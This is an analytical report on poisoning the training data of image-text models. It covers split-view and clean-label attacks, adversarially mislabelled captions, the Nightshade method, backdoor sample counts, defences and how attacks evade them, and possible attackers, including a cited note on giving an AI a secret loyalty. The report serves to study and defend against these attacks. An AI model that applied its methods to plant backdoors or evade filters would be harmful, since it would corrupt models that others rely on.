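It is also uncertain how well the method would work at that scale. The largest dataset in the study was Conceptual 12M, where the AUC stayed above 99% for most attacks but fell from 97% to 90% for the clean-label one. Poison in a web-scale dataset might also be much rarer. Carlini and colleagues poisoned 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, a share about 40 times smaller than the lowest that Huang and colleagues tried. Rarer poison could be easier to detect, because two poisoned images would almost never land in the same batch. But the method would also have to distinguish the poison from far more unusual but harmless pairs. Discarding even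 1% of Re-LAION-5B would remove 55 million pairs, probably including many pictures of rare animals and obscure machinery, and the loss might not show up in ImageNet accuracy.

Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the detector and can interfere with training to make the poisoned images look less unusual. Detection improved slightly. They call this setting unrealistic because a poisoner controls only the data. The test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker designed the images with the detector in mind.

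Li and colleagues did test their own detector, TraceGuard, against attackers with complete knowledge of it. TraceGuard combines six measures, such as how often a phrase recurs and whether images that look alike have similar captions. It uses ready-made encoders, so it doesn't require training a model on the suspect data first. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. But some of the attacks designed to evade it got through, and it also discarded clean pairs from datasets with no poison.

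Chen and colleagues' detector can catch all the poison in Conceptual Captions, but also removes 5.8% of the clean pairs on average. This result looks less relevant to split-view poisoning, because their tests poisoned 0.5% of the data and the detector exploits the attackers' use of a few caption templates, such as "an image of a cat". The captions already attached to a lapsed domain's links will vary a lot more.

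### Rewriting the captions

Many developers now ignore the alt text and train on new captions written by a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text. They do this because better captions make better models. As of 2025, developers had done this for every image generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 whose makers had disclosed how they label their training images.

Recaptioning removes the mismatch between image and caption that most poisoning relies on. If an attacker swaps a picture of roses for one of a lorry, the new caption will describe a lorry. This particularly weakens split-view poisoning, and it requires no extra work from a developer who was going to rewrite the captions anyway. Recaptioning should do much less against clean-label poison, because a captioning model will still describe a photo of a toy with an orange sticker as a toy.

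Recaptioning also makes the captioning model a target. The researchers who tested the quality filters were studying an attack called adversarial mislabelling, in which the attacker alters a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough that the captioning model misdescribes it. The developer's own software might then write a detailed caption about a cat for a picture of a statue.

Researchers altered pictures to make captioning models describe them wrongly, then tested them on three open models. On average, the models wrote the intended wrong caption for 72% of the altered pictures from one dataset and 91% from another. The researchers then trained image generators on the captioned pictures. A request for one thing produced a picture of another about 95% of the time with 125 poisoned pairs per subject, and 58% of the time with 25.

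Those numbers are alarming, but the poison was far more concentrated than an outsider could hope to achieve on the web. The researchers poisoned a quarter of a 12,500-pair training set to attack 25 subjects at once. In their one experiment with a generator trained from scratch, the share was 2.5%. The models they tested were image generators, which learn differently from CLIP.

The attack is harder when the attacker can't inspect the captioning model. In that case, the basic version worked less than 1% of the time, but a stronger version fooled Microsoft's commercial service with 42% of the pictures and Google's with 45%. After the researchers reported this, Microsoft replied that the issue had no security impact.

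The obvious defence is to compare the new captions with the pictures. A similarity filter removed all of the basic poison, along with 5% of the clean pairs. That is much better than the overlap Chen and colleagues found would suggest, probably because model-written captions usually fit their pictures well, so the false ones stand out. But the filter caught only 6% of the poison from an attack redesigned to evade it.

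Cleaning every picture with another AI model reduced the mislabelling to under 2%, but it made the captions of unpoisoned pictures worse and took 26 days for 50,000 images on a single GPU. Choosing at random among captions from three models was more practical, but 38% of the poisoned pictures still got the wrong caption.

The open models in that study are now fairly old, but newer work has found similar weaknesses. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made captioning models produce chosen captions 94% to 96% of the time by altering about 1% of the image. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues) shows that subtle changes can make vision-language models answer confidently as if they were seeing a different picture. Both papers study models misreading images in use, so they don't settle how well the same changes would poison a large training set.

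### Training that tolerates poison

If some poison survives curation, a developer can still try to stop the model from learning it, or remove its effect afterward. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) repairs a poisoned model by training it further on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. This training matches images to captions, and also teaches the model to represent each image similarly to an altered copy of itself and each caption similarly to a reworded copy. Learning about images separately from captions is meant to weaken the false link between the trigger and the target.

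This defense worked against the attacks tested, but the developer needs data known to be clean. When a model was trained on poisoned data with the same objectives from the start, the simplest backdoor still succeeded 91% of the time.

SafeCLIP, from *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), doesn't need a clean dataset. It sorts the pairs into a safe set and a risky set during training, and matches images to captions only in the safe set. Huang and colleagues found that it stopped the simplest backdoor completely but left targeted poisoning at a 100% success rate. (They were promoting a rival method, though theirs can be combined with SafeCLIP.)

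Newer attacks can also survive the repairs. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports a backdoor that still worked more than 96% of the time after CleanCLIP and several similar defences. These defences may be useful as a backup, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

### The odds of getting through

For text, there is now an estimate of how likely planted content is to survive the whole process. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who posts comments under web pages in the hope that they will end up in a language model's training data. They multiply three probabilities:

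P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment is captured, given that) × P(the page passes the filters, given both)

They estimated each one by simulation, without posting anything on real websites:

- Out of 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4% had comments.
- When they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of them.
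- Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training set. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let 28.8% through, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest.

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, the number that *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found sufficient for a backdoor. At that rate, 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

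This figure assumes that the attacker tries pages blindly. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts. But the attack could also be harder than the figure suggests, because only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the simulation ignores spam filters and moderators that might delete the comments before a crawler arrives.

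The filters removed most pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with poisoned comments.

Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting, in which a language model paraphrases web pages to improve the prose. Claims such as "Citroen is better than Renault" survived in 65% of documents, but a meaningless trigger string survived in only 7%. Recaptioning should remove more false claims than paraphrasing does, because the captioning model can describe the picture without using the web page's text.

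Small language models were trained on poisoned data to test whether the surviving comments would matter. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the attacker's chosen brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so about 14% of the original gap remained. In the smallest model, about 40% remained. Larger models therefore seem to lose the effect of this kind of poison more easily, although all of these models are tiny by commercial standards.

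Together, these results do not show that 190,000 comments can change a model's opinions. The lowest dose in the training experiments was 0.001% of the text, which is roughly 10,000 comments for the largest model, not 250. The figure of 250 applies to backdoors with a trigger, and paraphrasing removes most triggers.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent estimate for images. For split-view poisoning, the first two probabilities would be close to 1 for anyone who downloads the list after the attacker has bought the domains, so the result would depend almost entirely on the filters. If a trainer kept the best 30% of pairs and the poisoned pairs scored no worse than average, about 300 of the 1,000 images in Carlini and colleagues' simulated attack would get through. If the trainer also rewrote the captions, hardly any of those 300 would still have a false caption, unless the attacker had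 designed the images to fool the captioning model.

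## Does poison that gets through change the trained model?

Several research groups have independently shown that a small amount of poison can change a small CLIP model. For models trained on hundreds of millions of pairs, the evidence comes from a single training run, which didn't include a backdoor.

### Three pictures in three million

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis showed that an attacker can poison CLIP models by altering a far smaller share of the training data than earlier attacks on image classifiers needed. At the earlier rates, an attacker would have had to alter about a million images in OpenAI's original CLIP dataset, which Carlini and Terzis thought unrealistic.

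For targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one picture x′ and a wrong label for it, such as "basketball", and collects captions that mention basketballs. The poison set is:

P = {(x′, c) : c is in the caption set}

The same picture therefore appears many times, each time with a different caption. If the caption were always the same, training could fit the false pair by changing the text encoder instead of the image encoder. Moving one picture's embedding is easier than moving the embeddings of many different captions.

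For a backdoor, the attacker uses many pictures xᵢ and adds the trigger to each one:

P = {(xᵢ + trigger, c) : c is in the caption set}

The pictures have nothing in common except the trigger, so the trigger is what the model comes to associate with the captions.

Carlini and Terzis trained models on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. With three poisoned pairs, a model labelled the attacker's chosen picture with the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs worked 20% of the time. A backdoor triggered by a checkerboard patch covering about half a percent of the picture took 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, to work about 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models was measurably worse at ordinary labelling.

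Some of their other results are less encouraging for an attacker. With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch that always sat in the same corner produced a backdoor, but it weakened when the patch appeared elsewhere in a test picture. When the researchers placed the 75 patches at random, the model barely learned the backdoor. Random placement worked better than a fixed corner only above about 300 pairs. A physical sticker on a box of fireworks would appear in different places, sizes and lighting, so it would probably need more poison than a digital patch in a fixed corner.

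A backdoor that worked in zero-shot classification sometimes failed when the researchers trained a small classifier on the model's embeddings, which is a common way to use CLIP. They couldn't explain these failures, which didn't occur with targeted poisoning.

### One run on LAION-400M

In those experiments the attacker could choose the captions, and the datasets were much smaller than the ones developers use. Carlini and colleagues removed both advantages in 2023. They replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained one model on it using OpenCLIP, the open-source version of CLIP's training code. The model was a ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer.

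In one experiment, researchers chose an unrelated picture for each of ten ImageNet labels and used it to replace 1,000 images whose existing captions contained the label's name. Each set of 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model assigned the intended label to six of the ten pictures.

Ten other harmless pictures each replaced 1,000 images from entries that LAION had tagged as unsafe, with the aim of making Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag those pictures. This worked for nine of the ten. (The paper's main text gives "above 90%", but the appendix gives 90%.) This goal was easier, probably because the filter flags a picture that comes close enough to any concept on a list, whereas a mislabelled picture has to end up closer to the attacker's label than to any of the 999 others.

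This is the best available evidence about learning at a realistic scale, and for targeted poisoning it is fairly persuasive. The attack worked more often than not, even though it was crude. Captions containing the word "apple" presumably include some about phones and laptops, and the attacker could not improve them.

The exact rates are much less reliable. Six successes in ten pictures give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true rate. All twenty attacks also shared one model, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The researchers had picked labels with plenty of captions on cheap domains, so we can't infer from these rates how often attacks on rarer targets would succeed.

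The set-up also favored the attacker because all 1,000 copies of each picture reached the model. The researchers tested only that number of copies, so we can't tell whether the success rate would have stayed the same or collapsed if filters had removed 700 of them.

They also tested the model on the same pictures they had planted. Success on those pictures would be enough for the restaurant owner's rival, since the booking sites all use one photograph, but not for someone who wants a model to misidentify a politician in future photographs.

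A backdoor would avoid that limitation, and someone who controls lapsed domains could try to plant one by serving images that contain a trigger. Carlini and colleagues didn't test this. They ran all their attacks in one model because retraining CLIP is expensive. Expense is presumably also why no later experiment, including any from 2026, appears to match theirs in scale.

### How much do small experiments tell us?

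Most other experiments on poisoning CLIP use a few million pairs, and models trained on so little data are not very good. Nearly all the models that Huang and colleagues trained on Conceptual Captions labelled between 15% and 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly. OpenAI's best CLIP model scored about 76% in 2021.

It isn't clear whether better models are harder to poison. They have seen many more correct examples, which might outweigh the false ones. But Carlini and Terzis found that larger models were easier to backdoor. Their attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and always worked with 30 million. Even the largest of these is tiny by current standards, so the trend might not continue.

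Changing the type of image encoder can make a large difference. Huang and colleagues ran the same attacks on a ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer (ViT-B/16):

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (ViT) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Faint overlay of a cartoon cat | 0.1% | 76% | 96% |
| Faint repeating pattern | 0.1% | 67% | 83% |
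| Filter that changes the colours | 0.1% | 79% | 41% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.1% | 84% | 12% |
| Small patch, accurate captions (clean-label) | 0.07% | 95% | 19% |
| Targeted poisoning of one picture | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The drop for the clean-label attack is the most interesting, because accurate captions would help a backdoor survive similarity filters and recaptioning. If the attack best at getting through curation is also weak against modern encoders, the overall risk is lower than either result alone would suggest.

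But vision transformers are still vulnerable. The patch, the overlay and the repeating pattern all worked well on them, as did targeted poisoning. Judging by the computing time they report, Huang and colleagues appear to have trained only one model for each combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Vision transformers may also just need a higher dose of poison.

Success rates vary a lot between datasets, even with the same encoder. On a ResNet-50, the warping attack worked 84% of the time with Conceptual Captions, 92% with Conceptual 12M and 36% with RedCaps, a set of captioned pictures from Reddit. A rate measured on one small dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, let alone on a dataset a hundred times larger.

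The wording of the captions matters too. Huang and colleagues' patch worked every time with about 230 poisoned pairs, while Carlini and Terzis's worked about half the time with 300. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues used captions such as "a photo of a banana", which match the wording of the zero-shot test, while Carlini and Terzis used ordinary captions from the dataset for their backdoor.

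Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, measured the effect of captions more directly. They attacked 24 pictures, with 35 captions for each, in models trained on 1 million pairs. An earlier method, which reuses existing captions about the target, worked on 15 of the 24. When they selected and rewrote captions so that the background details also suited the target, the attack worked on 23.

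This makes split-view poisoning look somewhat weaker, because the attacker can't rewrite the captions.

Yao and colleagues also put triggers in text instead of images. After they poisoned the captions of 50 boat pictures, adding a certain sentence to a search query made a boat the top result 99% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. So an attacker can target the text encoder as well, and a defender who looks only for strange pictures would miss the attack. The model was again small, and the attacker needs control over the captions.

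### Poisoning chatbots that accept pictures

The CLIP experiments measure a narrow harm, mislabeled pictures, while *Shadowcast* describes a broader one. It poisoned LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that accepts pictures, and tested it on photographs that weren't in the training data. With 50 poisoned examples and no trigger, the chatbot identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95% of the time, and mistook a car's check-engine light for the low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Poisoning could also make the chatbot explain at length why junk food was nutritious, and human raters found the answers coherent.

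(The unpoisoned chatbot already described playing video games as good for children's physical health in about half of the test pictures, so a success rate for this kind of attack means little without a baseline.)

However, these results are very weak evidence about web-scale poisoning. The researchers mixed the 50 poisoned examples with only 3,500 clean ones, so the poison made up about 1.4% of the data, more than 5,000 times its share in the LAION-400M experiment. They also added the poison during fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers adapt a model using a small, usually carefully chosen dataset. An outsider would find it much harder to get poison into such a dataset than into a list of links.

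Newer work has the same limitation. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes tests on four newer models of this kind, from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But the attack poisons the pairs of better and worse answers that a model learns from after it has learned to connect images and text. It is much more relevant to a company that buys or crowdsources such answers than to one worried about its web crawl.

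### Number or share?

The threat from web-scale poisoning depends heavily on whether the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the dataset. If a few hundred are always enough, larger datasets are easier to attack because they give the attacker more places to put those examples. If the attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, larger datasets offer some protection.

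For text, the best evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set.

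Each poisoned document consisted of normal text, a trigger phrase, and then random gibberish. This was meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the phrase. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 is enough to make the output noticeably worse.

The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four sizes with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack was no less effective when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

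The researchers found the same pattern in two other set-ups. In one, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

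Gibberish is a mild harm and probably easy to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to produce. In the language-switching test, the backdoor slowly faded when training continued on clean text.

There is some evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for images too, but only over a small range of dataset sizes. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The backdoor stayed about equally strong, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to 1 million but weakened at 2 million and 3 million. So the number needed may be constant above some threshold, or it may rise slowly as the dataset grows. LAION-400M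 is more than 130 times larger than the largest dataset in that test.

For targeted poisoning, the published results look less like a constant number:

| Experiment | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per target | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues, reused captions | 1 million | 35 | 0.0035% | 63% |
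| Carlini and colleagues | 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% |

The 1,000 poisoned pairs succeeded at almost the same rate as the 35, though they should have worked far better if only the number mattered. This suggests that an attacker who wants to change how a model classifies one picture needs more poison in a larger dataset. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different encoders and captions, and the LAION-400M model had twenty attacks in it at once.

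Targeted poisoning may need more poisoned examples as the training set grows. A larger dataset contains more accurately captioned pictures that resemble the target, and these should pull the target's embedding back towards the right description. A backdoor with an unusual trigger doesn't face the same competition, because hardly any clean examples contain the trigger. A constant number of poisoned examples is therefore more likely to be enough for a backdoor than for targeted poisoning, although nobody has tested this explanation.

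Differences in training also make it risky to apply the figure of 250 to images. A language model learns by predicting each successive piece of a text, so one poisoned document gives it hundreds of chances to learn that gibberish follows the trigger. A CLIP model gets only one correct match from each image-text pair on each pass through the data.

CLIP researchers train on the same data repeatedly, which exposes the model to poisoned examples more often. The LAION-400M model went through its dataset 32 times, so it was trained on planted pictures about 32,000 times in total. A developer with billions of image-text pairs might go through them far fewer times, which could weaken the poison.

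Even for text, the relationship may be too complicated to describe with a single number. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a language model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the newer experiments measured how much poison damages performance on clean text, not how well the model learns a trigger.

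The answer may not matter much to someone who buys lapsed domains. If a backdoor always needs 0.01% of the data, that is about 40,800 images in LAION-400M, which $60 would have bought in 2023. Finding enough captions that mention the target would be harder, since the cheapest domains host pictures of many different things.

Whether poisoning takes a certain percentage of the dataset or a fixed number of pictures matters a great deal to someone who can only post new pictures and hope that a crawler finds them. In a dataset the size of Re-LAION-5B, 0.01% is 550,000 pictures, all of which would have to be collected and survive filtering. If a few hundred were enough, one patient person could manage it.

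## Who would do it, and what would they gain?

Whether anyone would use these attacks depends on what they would gain and what else they could do with the same time and money. Two groups have openly said they want to poison AI training data: artists who object to the use of their work, and activists who want to damage AI. Propagandists and marketers have shown that they want to influence what chatbots say, though mostly through text. States, insiders and people trying to evade image moderation might also want to poison image datasets, but this is still hypothetical.

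### Artists and Nightshade

In December 2022, artists flooded the portfolio site ArtStation with copies of a "No AI" image to protest the AI-generated pictures there. They wanted the site to change its rules. A duplicate filter would have removed nearly all the copies, so the protest was unlikely to damage a model.

Nightshade is a much more serious attempt. It is a free program that a group at the University of Chicago, led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao, released in January 2024. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe the method, which goes roughly as follows:

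1. The user starts with a picture of, say, a dog, and a caption that mentions a dog.
2. An image generator produces a typical picture of something else, such as a cat.
3. The program alters the dog picture slightly, so that an image generator's encoder represents it almost as it represents the cat.
4. The user posts the altered picture with its accurate caption.

In symbols, if x is the dog picture, a is the cat picture and F is the encoder, the program looks for a small change δ that solves:

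minimise D(F(x + δ), F(a)), subject to the visible change in x staying below a limit p

Here D measures the distance between two embeddings. A person looking at the result still sees a dog. An image generator trained on it learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat, and after enough of these examples it produces cats when users ask for dogs.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes Nightshade as a clean-label attack, because the picture and caption agree. A filter that compares the two with a different encoder will probably see a dog captioned "dog" and keep the pair. Recaptioning may not help either. If the captioning model also sees a dog, it writes "dog", and the poison is intact. (Oddly, a captioning model that fell for the trick would write "cat", which would make the pair consistent again and fairly harmless.)

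Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set. Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, drew for a chosen prompt. They give two reasons. A generator may train on billions of images, but only a tiny fraction of them show any one concept, so the attacker has far fewer clean images to outweigh. Their program also steers the poisoned images towards clear, typical examples of the wrong concept, so the images' effects on the model reinforce one another. The damage spread to related prompts, and attacking many unrelated concepts at once made the model worse at generating images in general.

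Shan and colleagues got the figure of 100 by training the finished SDXL model on about 100,000 more pairs, rather than training it from scratch. If one caption in a thousand mentions a dog, about 100 of those pairs would show dogs, and 100 poisoned pictures would make up half the dog pictures the model saw during that extra training. At the same rate, a list the size of Re-LAION-5B would contain 5.5 million dog pictures. For common concepts, then, the result applies more to updating a model than to building one. But a minor artist's name or an obscure fantasy creature might appear only a few hundred times even in a web-scale dataset, so 100 poisoned pictures could still have a large effect on how a model learns it.

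People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of online conflict over AI. The same group also makes Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style from imitation. By June 2025, the two tools had almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

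We can't tell from downloads how many treated pictures people posted. Suppose each of the first 250,000 users posted ten, spread evenly over 10,000 concepts. That would be 250 per concept, well above 100, but only 2.5 million pictures in total, scattered across the web. Shan and colleagues expect that trainers will never collect most of the poison, because the people posting it don't know which sites a trainer will use or when. That is why they put so much effort into making each picture potent.

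Nightshade's makers say their aim is economic. MediaNama (2024) quotes them complaining that trainers can ignore opt-out lists without consequences, and saying that the tool's goal is "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive, so that licensing becomes a viable alternative. Zhao told Axios, in *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023), that he wanted to impose a price on behaviour he considers unethical, and conceded that a cat-and-mouse game with developers was likely.

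This makes success easier for artists than for most other poisoners. They succeed if developers spend so much on checking scraped pictures, or worry so much about them, that paying artists looks cheaper, even if no model ever draws a cat instead of a dog. An individual artist also risks almost nothing by taking part, since the program is free and the artist was going to post the picture anyway.

### Can trainers clean it off?

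The economic aim depends on cleaning being expensive, and later work suggests that it isn't. In the paper *LightShed*, presented in August 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger report a detector that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no untreated ones. It can also remove the poison.

LightShed exploits the fact that Nightshade is public. Anyone can run the program on ordinary pictures and study what it adds. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the changes that such tools make are more regular than the pictures underneath. LightShed trains a network to ignore the content of a picture and reconstruct only the added pattern. If the reconstruction looks like a protection tool's work, the software subtracts it:

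cleaned picture = posted picture − reconstructed pattern

Foerster and colleagues found that one model could recognise several tools' patterns. A new tool might still evade it for a while, but an artist can't update pictures that other people have already copied, so those pictures have to withstand every cleaning method invented later.

More recent work suggests that a trainer may not need to study the tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models and simply asked them to remove noise. This defeated protections in eight case studies covering six kinds of scheme, and it outperformed the specialised removal methods they compared it with. Larger and newer editing models did better. The researchers tried and failed to design protections that would survive the method.

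They didn't test Nightshade. The closest scheme they tested was Mist, which is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's style. Their method also requires running an image generator on every picture, which takes little computation for someone copying one illustrator but a lot for billions of scraped images. LightShed looks more relevant to web-scale training, because a trainer only has to detect the treated pictures, not repair them.

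If trainers discard those pictures, however, the artists still gain something, because their work stays out of the model, as many of them originally asked. They lose only if trainers clean the pictures and use them, as the University of Cambridge warned they could.

Some trainers may not bother with either. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which protections weakened after trainers adapted their methods or simply enlarged the images. They also found a few Reddit posts by AI enthusiasts who reported training on treated images without trouble. Those posts are weak evidence, since hobbyists rarely publish enough detail to show which tool they tested or how carefully.

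### Activists who want models to fail

Nightshade's makers want developers to pay for data, while the people behind Poison Fountain want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to the project's website, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The site cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species. A member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that "what's left is weapons" because regulation could no longer stop a technology that had already spread around the world.

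The project started around the turn of 2026. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, while Landymore reported in mid-January that it had launched the previous week. The *Register*'s source said that the project's members work for major American AI companies. None has been named publicly, so this claim rests on one anonymous participant.

The project seems to depend on very few people. Zhang and colleagues describe a service run by its developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit community and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Website owners configure their servers to pass requests from AI crawlers to the service, which returns newly generated text or code. One person can supply many websites this way, because each new version reaches all participating sites at once without any work by their owners.

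Poison Fountain produces mostly fake technical documentation and faulty program code, and doesn't target images. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples by hand and found at least one deliberate-looking defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of them. The rest were apparently harmless. Filters from an open code dataset passed 93.6% of the project's code, compared with 95.0% of real code. But the dataset's builders would find the project's code only if someone first uploaded it to public repositories. Some of the project's output has since turned up in Common Crawl.

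For image-text models, the project matters mainly as evidence that someone will maintain poisoning infrastructure for months without any prospect of profit, and that some website owners will help. Their motive isn't specific to text. Activists may have chosen code because developers value it highly and subtle bugs are easy to generate, or because chatbots and coding assistants are the AI products they dislike most.

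It isn't clear how many people share the motive. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that hopes to make future systems, including image generators, too unreliable to trust. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) compares data poisoning with older acts of workplace sabotage, such as hotel staff putting salt in sugar bowls.

Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of these (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, but they mostly counted Nightshade as "image cloaking", a category for tools that alter pictures to prevent their use in training. Nightshade came up in 465 posts, seven times as many as Poison Fountain, so 4.6% is a large underestimate of the popularity of poisoning in the broad sense, and most of the interest is in images.

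Posts about a tool don't show how many people use it. In the anti-AI communities, 59% of the posts about cloaking, poisoning and similar tools only discussed them, while 31% urged people to use one. Nearly half of the threads in which someone released a tool in these communities also contained doubts about whether it would work.

### Propagandists, advertisers and spammers

Propagandists already try to influence chatbots. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that publish huge numbers of cheap pro-Russian articles to make false stories look like common knowledge. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025), analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that popular chatbots were repeating the network's claims.

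Pictures would add little to this. A propagandist could try to teach a model to mistake one army's soldiers for another's in photographs, or to associate a particular politician's face with the word "criminal". *Shadowcast* showed that a small fine-tuning set could make a chatbot confuse two presidents. But an article can make the accusation directly, whereas the propagandist would have to get the pictures into a web-scale dataset and through curation, then wait for people to ask about the right kind of photo.

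Advertisers have a clearer use for images. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoning that makes an image generator insert a company's logo into its pictures even when the user hasn't mentioned the brand. If it worked in a popular generator, the company would get free product placement in millions of images, but the logo would also make the company a suspect. A well-known firm has a lot to lose from that, whereas a seller of counterfeit pills or gambling accounts might not care.

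Nobody has shown that a real advertiser tried this. Companies do spend money on influencing AI systems in other ways, but these aren't always clearly distinct from poisoning. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that planting content for AI systems to repeat might be called poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective (*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, 2026). The experiment by Graf and colleagues, in which planted comments made small language models favour one car maker over another, could fit either description.

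### Attackers without a track record

People who sell banned goods or share forbidden pictures have an obvious reason to want a backdoor in an image checker. The fireworks seller with the orange sticker could then post any number of photos without adjusting each one. The gain could be large, but only if the seller's marketplace uses a model that has learned the backdoor.

In the closest experiment, Carlini and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion's safety filter and made it flag harmless pictures as sexual content. This would be more useful to someone who wants to suppress a picture, such as a campaign poster or a photo of a protest, than to someone who wants to get a forbidden one past the filter. The attack's main limitation is that it works only on specific images chosen in advance, but that would also benefit someone trying to suppress a particular picture.

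States have the money and patience that the attack seems to require. They could buy lapsed domains by the thousand, train test models on the resulting data, and wait years for a result. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, considers an extreme version in which someone uses poisoned data to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty, and the system later helps that person to seize power. The note describes a possible threat and isn't specific to images. A secret loyalty is far more complicated than anything researchers have taught a model through a web-scale image dataset, where the best demonstration so far made a model mislabel six pictures out of ten.

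An insider at an AI company could gain as much as a state could, but has less reason to use the web. An employee with access to the training data can add poison after the filters have run and can choose the model it goes into. Posting poisoned pictures online would make sense mainly as a way to avoid leaving traces in the company's systems. It is more plausible that an insider would tell an outsider which lists the company downloads, when it downloads them and which filters it uses. That would remove much of the outsider's uncertainty. If Poison Fountain's members do work for AI companies, they are well placed to share this information, though there is no sign that they have.

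### Why most of them would do something else

Poisoning is slow. Even CommonPool's newest links were months old when the list came out. Split-view poisoning is faster because it exploits lists that already exist, but the attacker must still wait for someone to download the images, train a model and build a product on it. By then, the election or sales season the attacker wanted to influence may be over.

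The attacker also can't be sure that the poison will be included, and can't choose who receives it. Graf and colleagues put the chance of inclusion at about 0.13% per attempt for comments on web pages. Even someone who buys a listed domain can't tell whether the next download will go to a student or a company.

Poisoners also get poor feedback. A spammer learns within minutes whether an email got through and can adjust the next one, but a poisoner may wait a year, see no effect, and not know whether a filter removed the images or the model just didn't learn from them.

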